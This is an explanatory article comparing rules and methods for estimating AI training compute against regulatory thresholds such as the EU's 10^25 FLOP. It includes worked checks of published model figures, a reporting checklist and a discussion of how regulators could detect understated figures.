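Many developers start from an existing model. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI and the Commission include the base model's compute in the total, but Casper and colleagues would leave it out because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free.

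Their rule therefore sometimes counts less compute than Epoch AI's. If a company downloaded an open model that had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and fine-tuned it with another 10^22, its total would be about 9 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's rule and 10^22 by theirs, about 900 times less. They acknowledge that a little further training can substantially change a capable model, and suggest that regulators may want a separate threshold for models modified this way.

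In Epoch AI's database, the compute field for a model built on a previously published base model includes the base model's training, but the training-time field doesn't. A reader who checked the compute figure by multiplying the listed time by the number of chips would count only the later training, and might wrongly conclude that the figure was too high.

The same pretraining can also be included in the totals of several models. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January 2026 article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in any source cited here, and Epoch AI treats even the link between GPT-4o and o1 as a best guess. If this is true, a list of those models' training compute would count GPT-4o's pretraining once for each model.

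### One model under four rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A developer pretrained a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Five trillion of those tokens were synthetic. To get them, the developer generated 10 trillion tokens with an unreleased 200-billion-parameter model and discarded half. Generating all 10 trillion took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

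Reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens took another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The company also discarded an earlier run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Recomputing all activations increased pretraining compute by a third, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The next table gives what each rule counts, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
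|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Synthetic data | 0 (silent) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discarded run | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Recomputation | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9.4** | **13.4** | **19.4** | **9.4** |

The model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP under Epoch AI's rule but above it under the Commission's. A forecasting question with the same threshold could therefore resolve No on Epoch AI's estimate even though the developer had to notify the Commission that its model exceeded it. The Forum's total is less certain because the Forum doesn't mention synthetic data, which is assumed here to be excluded. If the Forum meant to include it, its total would match the Commission's.

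Publishing the synthetic text could reverse the Commission's answer. Its guidelines exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. The total would then fall to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP with no change to the model. That reasoning makes sense for text a company finds online, but much less for text it generated itself. Casper and colleagues noticed a similar loophole for open models. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

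Their own total of 19.4 may be too low because it leaves out the training of the 200-billion-parameter generator, which they would probably count if the company had trained it for this project. Training the generator on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the new model's pretraining.

The reinforcement learning figure assumes that the model trained once on every token it generated. If it had generated 24 tokens for each one it trained on, as the agents in *Divergent Paths* did, reinforcement learning would have taken 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's training compute would then exceed 10^25 FLOP under all four rules, if they count rollouts the company never trained on.

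At least one real model is about this close to the threshold. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion pretraining tokens, which works out to at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 7% would put the model past 10^25 FLOP, so its legal position could depend on whether the specialists' training counts.

### How much compute comes after pretraining

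When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered whether a rule counted the rest. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pretraining compute. Growth that fast can't continue for long once reasoning training is as large as pretraining, because total training compute would have to grow nearly as fast.

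Cursor has reported the highest shares. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the share of additional training and reinforcement learning as 85%. These are Cursor's claims about its own products, and it doesn't explain whether it measured operations, chip-hours or money.

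Shares of chip-hours and shares of operations differ because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and, in their main text, 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If Cursor's later training ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, 85% of the chip-hours would be about 74% of the operations. Cursor is also unusual because it took its base model from another developer and could put its whole budget into later training.

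*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, reports a much lower share for post-training. Pretraining took most of the chip-hours, while post-training of the 32-billion-parameter model lasted about nine days. Those nine days included several runs of each stage to find good settings, so the operation count for the released model is even lower if discarded runs are excluded.

Research on how best to divide a training budget doesn't clearly predict that post-training's share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified system, found that the best share first rose with the total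 budget and then fell, and that pretraining always received the most. Neither study covers anything near frontier size, and none of the companies above is known for the very largest training runs. Post-training is plausibly now a substantial part of those runs, but its share could be anywhere from a tenth to more than half.

If the share is large, it matters what counts as reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute among generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating the answers. Some systems use an additional model to evaluate the answers. The Commission exempts the training of such reward models but doesn't mention the compute for running them.

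How a developer organises the work can matter even more. Suppose the invented model had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, as much as for pretraining. Its total under the Commission's rule would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company had instead done the same reinforcement learning on specialist models and distilled them into the final one, the exemption for teacher models could reduce the total to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, plus the compute used for distillation.

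## What must a paper report for a given accuracy?

The closer a model is to a threshold, the more accurate the estimate of its training compute needs to be. Llama 2 70B would still be below 10^27 FLOP even if its estimate were a thousand times too low, whereas Grok 4 would have reached 10^27 if its true figure were twice the estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the EU's threshold that an outsider would need a very detailed paper to tell which side it is on.

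### The tolerances in use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets the strictest tolerance, 5% for approximations. Besides the embedding, developers can leave out several small steps, such as the router's arithmetic in a mixture-of-experts model. The limit applies to simplifications by a developer with complete records. It doesn't guarantee that the final figure is within 5% of the truth, and the Forum sets no separate limit for errors in the hardware method.

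The European Commission lets companies estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement". They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for the difficulty of getting a precise figure, for example when a company makes its estimate before training ends.

The 30% applies to the reported estimate. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value can be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model could exceed the EU threshold even though the company's estimate was below it and within the permitted margin. The guidelines don't specify how confident the company must be that the true value is in this range.

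Epoch AI estimates compute from outside the labs and uses much wider tolerances. It gives entries in its database one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. The factor of 31 comes from measuring uncertainty in steps of half a power of ten, where 10^0.5 is about 3 and 10^1.5 is about 31.

| Label | Tolerance | Interval for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
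| Confident | 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | A published figure, or a calculation in which only utilisation is a guess |
| Likely | 10x | 10^25 to 10^27 | A calculation with further gaps, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | About 31x | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Plausible ranges for unpublished hardware and training time, or leaks |

If the labels are well calibrated, about one true value in ten falls outside its interval. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the switch to this definition. The FAQ in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes Confident entries simply as accurate within a factor of 3, which overstates their certainty.

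### How Epoch AI assigns its labels

Epoch AI labels an estimate according to which parts are uncertain and by how much. An entry is Confident if the developer published the figure or everything needed to calculate it. It is usually still Confident if staff had to guess only the utilisation, because utilisation for language models typically falls within a fairly narrow range. If more information is missing, the label can drop to Likely. The GPT-4 entry is Speculative because Epoch AI had to work out the chips and training time from secondhand reports.

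Taken literally, GPT-4's label means that its training compute was between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from below Llama 2 70B's compute to above Grok 4's. Epoch AI probably considers most of that range very unlikely, but it gives the same label to any estimate too uncertain for "Likely".

The "Confident" label also covers estimates of very different quality. It applies both to Llama 2 70B, whose two compute calculations differ by only 9%, and to a model whose compute estimate could be off by a factor of 2.5. A reader has to open the notes for each entry to tell them apart.

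The label also doesn't always describe training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, it applies to the most uncertain of three values: training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. A model's entry might be marked Likely because the size of its dataset is unclear, even if the developer published the exact training compute. About 95% of entries have a confidence status but only 38% have a compute figure, so many labels must refer only to the model's size or data.

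### How errors combine

Both formulas for training compute multiply their inputs, so a percentage error in one input produces the same percentage error in the estimate. If a run used 10% more chip-hours than the paper reports, it used 10% more compute than estimated, other things being equal.

Suppose a paper says a company trained a model on 10,000 H100 chips for "about three months". An outsider takes this to mean 90 days, give or take 10%, and assumes 40% utilisation, give or take 20% (between 32% and 48%). With a 16-bit peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, the estimate is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

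If both inputs are too low by the full amount, the true value is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times the estimate, or 32% higher. If both are too high, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the estimate, or 28% lower. But if the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. The usual rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.10² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.22.

The combined error is therefore about 22%, which puts the true value between about 2.4 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

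Because the errors are squared, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the combined error. In this example, halving the uncertainty about training time would reduce the combined error only from 22% to 21%, whereas halving the uncertainty about utilisation would reduce it to 14%. An outsider who can ask a developer only one question should therefore ask about the least certain input.

Percentages don't work well for large errors, because a value three times too high is off by 200% and one three times too low by only 67%. For these it is better to combine the logarithms of the factors. If one input is uncertain by a factor f and another by a factor g, the combined factor F is given by

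(ln F)² = (ln f)² + (ln g)².

Independent uncertainties of 3x and 2x therefore combine to about 3.7x rather than 6x.

Errors aren't always independent. The hardware estimate for Beam was 70% too high, largely because the errors in utilisation and running time both raised it.

### What operation counting needs

To count operations, an outsider needs the number of active parameters, the number of tokens including repeats, and the context length. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend applying the formula 6PD to each stage of training in most cases. This formula uses only the parameter and token counts. They checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that model's training used contexts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used 131,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count that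 includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

That is well within the Commission's 30% but just over the Forum's 5%. By the smaller of the usual counts, attention adds less than 5% only if the context is shorter than 0.6 times the model's width, or about 4,900 tokens for a width of 8,192. Most large models train on longer contexts, so for an estimate to be accurate within 5%, a paper must also report the width and, as in Beam's case, the kind of attention.

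Rounding can matter too. A developer that reports 1 × 10^13 tokens to one significant figure may have used nearly 1.5 × 10^13, or 50% more. With two significant figures, the error is at most 5%. If the parameter count is also rounded to two figures, the product of the two counts could be off by up to 10%, so an estimate within 5% needs both counts to three figures.

Developers sometimes describe the amount of training data only with a word, such as "trillions" of tokens. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion, a sixteenfold range. An outsider who chose 8 trillion, the geometric midpoint, could be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction. Epoch AI would have to widen its label because of this uncertainty alone.

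### What the hardware method needs

The hardware method needs the chip model, the number of chip-hours, the number format, and the mean utilisation over those hours. It doesn't need a separate record for every chip. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, which would make individual logs unwieldy, and they suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for the whole run.

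Utilisation is the detail most often missing, so Epoch AI's database holds a complete set of inputs for at most 63 models. For the rest, an outsider might assume the geometric mean of the typical 30–50% range, which is √(0.30 × 0.50), or about 39%. If the true utilisation was 30%, the true compute is 23% lower than the estimate, and if it was 50%, 29% higher. A missing utilisation figure can therefore cause an error almost as large as the Commission's 30% margin, even if every other input is exact.

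Assuming 40% instead makes the error 25% in each direction. That leaves slightly more room, but if the true utilisation was 50%, a further error of about 4% in the same direction would push the combined error over the limit.

The bigger problem is that 30–50% is only a typical range for utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%, and Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining. Epoch AI's older guide to estimating compute cites reported values of 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. An outsider who knew only Beam's hardware and its 21.9 days of pretraining, and assumed 39% utilisation, would have estimated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about three times the figure from operation counting and just over the EU threshold. Without a published utilisation, the hardware method can usually be relied on for an estimate within 3x, but not within 30%.

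An unreported number format can add more uncertainty to an estimate than unreported utilisation. MedBERT's week of training would come to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP at 30% of the V100's top 16-bit speed. The details missing from the paper make this uncertain by a factor of four, so the true figure might be as low as 5.7 × 10^18. The estimate is therefore rated Likely rather than Confident.

An estimator could limit the error by choosing a middle value. If the whole range is fourfold, 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP would be wrong by at most a factor of 2 in either direction. But utilisation is also uncertain. In its tests of image models on single chips, Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30–75%, which adds a factor of about 1.6 either way. In the worst case the two factors multiply to 3.2, just beyond the limit for Confident.

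Some clusters run several models at once in different formats, and their records may not show how much time went to each. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators assume the smallest format in that case. Its peak speed is the highest, so if the assumption is wrong, the estimate will be too high. This is reasonable for a regulator that wants to avoid missing a risky model, but a forecasting platform has no reason to prefer errors in one direction.

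When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI first looks at who trained the model and when, since Google, for example, usually uses its own chips. If that doesn't help, Epoch's older guide suggests using the average speed of the chips in papers from the same year. For 2020 the average 16-bit speed was 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but OpenAI trained ImageGPT that year on V100s, which have a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14. If OpenAI hadn't named the chip, using the average would have made the estimate 3.4 times too high.

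A missing training time is less serious than a missing number of chips. Large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so an outsider who knows the number of chips can assume 2.8 months and be off by a factor of about 1.4. The number of chips has no comparable default, because it can be anything from one to many thousands.

### Post-training needs its own account

Neither set of details covers post-training unless the developer reports it separately. Reinforcement learning needs a different compute formula from pretraining and usually runs at lower utilisation, so adding its tokens or chip-hours to the pretraining figures gives the wrong total.

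Total training compute is a sum of stages, so an error in one stage affects the total in proportion to that stage's size. If an outsider estimates that reinforcement learning made up 20% of the total, but its compute could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the true total could be from 10% lower to 20% higher than estimated. Even a rough figure for post-training is therefore worth publishing.

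If the developer publishes nothing about post-training, an outsider may have to count pretraining alone. If post-training is a share s of total compute, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the pretraining figure. An estimate that ignores post-training is therefore within 5% only if s is below about 5%, within 30% only if s is below 23%, and within a factor of 3 only if s is below two-thirds. If Cursor's figure of 85% for Composer 2.5 refers to operations, a reader who counted only the base model would get less than a sixth of the total.

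### What each missing detail costs

The errors below assume that everything else in the calculation is right.

| Missing detail | What an outsider might use instead | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Total parameters | 21 times too high for Beam |
| Number of tokens | 8 trillion, where the developer says "trillions" | 4 times too high or too low |
| Repeats of the data | The size of the dataset | 164 times too low in the European Commission's example |
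| Context length | 6PD without attention | About 6% too low for Llama 3.1 405B, and more at longer contexts |
| Chip model | The average chip of that year | 3.4 times too high for ImageGPT |
| Number format | A guess | Up to 4 times for MedBERT |
| Training time | 2.8 months | True value 29% lower to 41% higher |
| Utilisation | 39% | True value 23% lower to 29% higher, if the typical range holds |
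| Post-training | Pretraining only | From a tenth to more than half of the total missing |

The worst errors come from using the wrong number of parameters or tokens, and a developer could prevent them with a few words. A paper that gives "500 billion parameters" without saying how many are active is less useful for estimating compute than one that rounds the active number to the nearest ten billion. The number of passes through the data is often unclear too, and Epoch AI records it for only 22% of models.

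Even regulators may not get all the figures they need to redo a compute calculation. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice fill in a *Model Documentation Form* and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They enter the total number of parameters, training data size and training compute to two significant figures, and the number of chip-days to at least one significant figure. They must also describe how they measured the compute. But the form has no specific field for active parameters, number format or utilisation, so the AI Office might have to ask for more. National authorities get the compute only to the nearest power of ten, which won't always show whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP.

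### A reporting checklist

A developer can satisfy most readers by publishing its total to two significant figures and naming the accounting rule. The rule matters at every tolerance. In the earlier example, four rules gave totals from 9.4 × 10^24 to 19.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model, with no measurement error. Outsiders can check the total only if the developer also publishes the inputs for one of the two methods.

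| Detail | For 3x | For 30% | For 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both methods** | | | |
| Accounting rule | Name it | Name it | List every activity counted |
| Post-training | Say whether it was more than half of the total | Give a rough share of operations | Give the inputs for each stage |
| **Operation counting** | | | |
| Active parameters | One significant figure | Two | Three, and say whether embeddings count |
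| Tokens, including repeats | One significant figure | Two | Three |
| Context length | Only if most training used very long contexts | Tokens at each length | Also the width and kind of attention |
| **Hardware method** | | | |
| Chip model and number format | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each stage |
| Chip-hours | One significant figure | Two | Three |
| Mean utilisation over those hours | Optional for a typical large run | Two significant figures | Three |

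For 5% accuracy, the hardware method has little advantage, because a developer normally calculates utilisation from the operation count and could just as well publish that count.

Most of these details are useful to competitors. The number of active parameters indicates how much it costs to serve the model, since each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A rival could compare that cost with the company's prices to estimate its profit margin. The number of training tokens shows how much usable data the company has. Together with the parameter count, it also shows how the company divided its compute between a larger model and more data, a split it may have found only through expensive experiments. The context lengths and the kind of attention reveal how the company handles long documents with less compute.

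Rivals can use chip-hours to estimate what a run cost. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours and a cost of just under $6 million, which imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, and a rival could apply a similar price to any other developer's chip-hours. The number format shows whether a company has managed to train reliably with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation shows how good its engineers are at keeping the chips busy. A breakdown of post-training may be the most sensitive item, because it shows which of the newer methods the company considers worth paying for.

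The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to publish only which of three very broad size ranges each type of training data falls into. The Commission made the ranges broad to protect trade secrets, but they are of little use for estimating compute.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators partly because they think developers regard utilisation as less sensitive than a model's design or dataset size. Readers can calculate total training compute from chip-hours, chip model, number format and utilisation without being told the number of parameters or tokens. A rival would learn only the product of those two numbers, but one who could guess the model's size from its speed and price could then roughly estimate how much data the company used.

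## Do independent calculations agree where a paper allows a check?

Some developers publish enough for an outsider to calculate training compute twice, once from the parameters and tokens and once from the chips and hours. Erben and colleagues compared the two results for models in Epoch AI's database and found them close. They also cite an earlier study in which the results differed by at most a factor of two, even though some of the inputs were guesses. The gap is larger for two of the models below.

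### The 2017 Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a program for translating text. They estimated their own training compute from the hardware. The larger of their two main models trained for 3.5 days on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, and they assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

8 × (3.5 × 86,400) × (9.5 × 10^12) = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

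Epoch AI uses the same model as a worked example of operation counting and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a third as much.

The paper gives enough detail to redo the count. The model has 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps. Each batch held about 25,000 tokens of text to translate and about 25,000 tokens of finished translation. One half of the model reads the original and the other half writes the translation, so each parameter does arithmetic on only one of the two texts. D is therefore 25,000 × 300,000, or 7.5 billion tokens, and

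6 × (213 × 10^6) × (7.5 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Epoch AI's count is lower mainly because it sets the input width of each attention layer at 64, whereas in the paper it is the model's full width of 1,024. The 64 is the output width of each of the layer's 16 parallel heads. Correcting this raises Epoch AI's total to 9.3 × 10^18. Using the paper's vocabulary of 37,000 tokens instead of the 30,000 Epoch AI assumed raises it further to 9.7 × 10^18.

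The same mistake appears in Epoch AI's count of the model's parameters, where making the attention layers too narrow leaves out about 53 million. Epoch AI also adds about 54 million by counting three separate vocabulary tables, when the paper's model uses one table for all three purposes. The two errors nearly cancel, so comparing the total with the published 213 million doesn't reveal either one.

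The paper's own figure is still 2.4 times the corrected count. The likely cause is the assumed speed of 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is roughly the P100's peak for 32-bit numbers, and no training run sustains its peak. If the paper's figure assumes 100% utilisation, the operation count implies 42%, which is within Epoch AI's typical range. The smaller of the two models has 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours. Its operation count is 9.8 × 10^17 FLOP and its published figure is 3.3 × 10^18, which implies about 30% utilisation. The lower utilisation is plausible because small multiplications are harder to spread across a fast chip.

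A reader who added the two texts would use 15 billion tokens and get 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, only 17% below the paper's figure. The close match would make both figures seem correct, though each is about twice as high as it should be.

### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest one. Dividing that budget by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that uses a small Llama model to predict defects in 3D printing, describes the Llama 3 dataset as 15 trillion tokens. That count would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% less than Meta's figure, and rounding could explain the difference.

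This agreement is weak evidence because Meta probably calculated its budget with the same formula. Erben and colleagues cite a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a better test because it includes attention and readers can reproduce it from the model's published dimensions.

The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At 12d² parameters per layer, this comes to 406 billion parameters, which matches the model's name. Attention adds n/12d to the compute, or 4.2% at a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. About 5% of training used the longer context, so the average addition is

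0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67% ≈ 7.3%,

and the total is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The result is within about 1% of the published count.

Erben and colleagues put the cluster at 16,384 H100s. With a 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the cluster would do 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day and take 68 days to reach Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would take 136 days at 20% utilisation and 45 days at 60%. Large runs usually last two to four months, so Meta's figure is feasible. But with different choices of utilisation and run length, the same cluster could fit totals several times higher or lower.

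A stricter check would use the chip-hours for this one model. At 40% utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 27 million H100-hours. If the model used 30 million, utilisation would be 36%. Failures would explain little of any gap. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training but lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%, though Reflection AI's Beam lost far more time.

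### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

It also reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for export to China with slower connections between chips. The choice of peak speed can change the hardware estimate by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI has used an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for this chip. If the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in the European Commission's example, its 8-bit peak would be nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

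| Assumed peak speed (FLOP/s) | Estimate at 40% utilisation | Utilisation that would match the operation count |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, Epoch AI's figure: 1.5 × 10^15 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 16-bit, half of that: 7.5 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 46% |
| 8-bit, twice the H100's 16-bit peak: 1.98 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 17% |
| 16-bit, the H100's peak: 9.89 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 35% |

The 8-bit peak describes the run better because DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in FP8, in both the forward and backward passes. It kept higher precision for attention, the output table, the router and a few smaller steps. 16-bit operations run at half the speed, so if they make up a share f of the total, the average peak is the 8-bit peak divided by 1 + f. Even if they made up a fifth of the total, the average would be only 17% lower than the 8-bit peak.

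Yet the 16-bit peaks give more accurate estimates at 40% utilisation. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for data, so utilisation falls when it is measured against the higher 8-bit peak. Waiting was a particular problem for DeepSeek, because communication between chips took about as long as the calculations before it rearranged the work so that the two could overlap. The usual range of 30–50% probably reflects mostly 16-bit training, so an outsider who applies it to an 8-bit run will tend to overestimate its compute.

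The chip-hours may not be a separate measurement either. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 hours. The company may therefore have multiplied a typical rate by the token count instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the total would leave out time lost to failures, and an error in the token count would carry over into the hours. The lost time may have been small, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

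Two smaller items affect the comparison. DeepSeek trained an extra module that predicts tokens further ahead and that users can discard afterwards. Its operations also changed the main model's parameters, so they count as training, but a calculation from the 37 billion active parameters probably leaves them out. The module is one more layer plus another pass through the output table, so it should add no more than a few per cent. DeepSeek also spent 119,000 chip-hours extending the context after training on the 14.8 trillion tokens, so comparing its total of 2.788 million hours with those tokens would overstate the time by 5%.

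### The Commission's Model H

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models, labelled A to H. It counts operations for six and uses the hardware method for two, but calculates none of them both ways. Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, has the highest total. The Commission estimates it at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%.

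This figure looks strange when checked by operation counting. With 1 billion parameters, Model H would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, and no other model in the annex trained on more than 36 trillion. If Model H had trained on 10 trillion tokens, like Model G, its training compute would be 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-eleventh of this figure.

Low utilisation can explain only part of the gap, unless something went badly wrong with the run. At full speed the chips could have done 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the reported hours, so a total of 6 × 10^22 would mean a utilisation of under 5%. The smaller Transformer reached about 30% on the figures above with only 65 million parameters, even though small models use chips less efficiently. Even with 36 trillion tokens, Model H's utilisation would be only 16%, below the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal.

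Distillation could explain the rest. Model H may be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, though this is a guess from its size and probable hardware. According to *AdditiveLLM*, Llama 3.2 1B's pretraining used the scores that two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, gave to possible next tokens. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Getting scores from both larger models takes 2 × (8 + 70) × 10^9, or 1.56 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is 26 times as much.

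Scoring all 10 trillion tokens would take the teachers 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the chips could do in the reported hours even at full speed. But if the teachers scored only about 38% of the tokens, they and the student together would use about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission's 50% utilisation would be right. Distillation is a better explanation than low utilisation if Model H is a distilled model and its developer included the teachers' computation in the chip-hours. Failed runs or experiments in the same total could also account for some of the difference.

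The gap matters legally because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a threshold it chose using these eight examples. The Commission estimates that Model H is well above this threshold, but counting only the student's training on 10 trillion tokens would put it below. Whether the total should include the compute used to produce the teachers' scores depends on the accounting rule.

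### Two models from 2026

Beam allows the fullest check of any model released in 2026. Its two pretraining estimates are 3.2 and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the remaining gap probably comes mostly from rounding and from how Reflection AI averaged utilisation over the run. Beam's reinforcement learning compute is much harder to check, because an outsider would also need the average length of the rollouts and the share of generated tokens that the model trained on.

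For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the published parameters and tokens give only a lower limit on pretraining compute, 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. At that rate, V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 7.6 million H800-hours, and a published chip-hour total far from this would need an explanation, such as a newer chip. A full check would require the exact number of tokens, the type of chip and number format, the chip-hours for each stage, and separate figures for the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into the final one.

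### Consistent figures can still be false

Both methods use numbers from the developer, sometimes the same ones. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates a utilisation for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from one sentence in Meta's paper, which gives a speed of about 380 tokens per second for each of 2,048 A100 chips. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this is 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 47.5% of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12. The published result is 49.5% because it also counts the attention computation.

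Meta estimated that training on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 21 days. The hardware method, using that time and the 49.5% utilisation, gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and 6PD gives 5.5 × 10^23. The 4% difference comes from the attention term. If Meta had misreported the speed per chip, the estimated time and the utilisation would have changed in opposite directions, leaving the compute estimate the same.

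Agreement between the methods therefore shows that a developer's figures are consistent, but the figures could still all be wrong. Suppose a company used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and wanted to avoid the EU's rules for models above 10^25 FLOP. It could report half the tokens and half the chip-hours, and both methods would then agree on 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check declared figures by asking each company for both estimates and treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the company has broken the rules. They don't want regulators to read much into small gaps, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They acknowledge that this comparison can't detect fraud if the company supplies all the figures.

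A tenfold limit is also very loose, since a company could understate one of its two estimates by a factor of nine and remain within it. But a developer in Model H's position might honestly exceed the limit by including the teachers in its chip-hours and leaving them out of its operation count. A large gap is a good reason to ask the company for its inputs, but it is poor evidence of wrongdoing until the company has had a chance to explain it.

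Records kept by other companies would be harder to falsify. Erben and colleagues propose calculating chip-hours from the energy used in training, which the AI Act requires companies to document. Epoch AI's method for estimating power gives about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling. If the H800 draws the same power, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have used about 3.7 gigawatt-hours. A company that reported half its true chip-hours would have to halve its energy figure too, and that figure wouldn't match the electricity supplier's bills. Energy use doesn't determine utilisation, though, so this check catches false chip-hours more reliably than false operation counts.

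Cloud providers are another source, since they already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and often how busy the chips are. Multiplying the rented chips' peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work. More detailed workload data could tighten that limit. The approach is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and a determined developer could split a run among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for data to support their claims.

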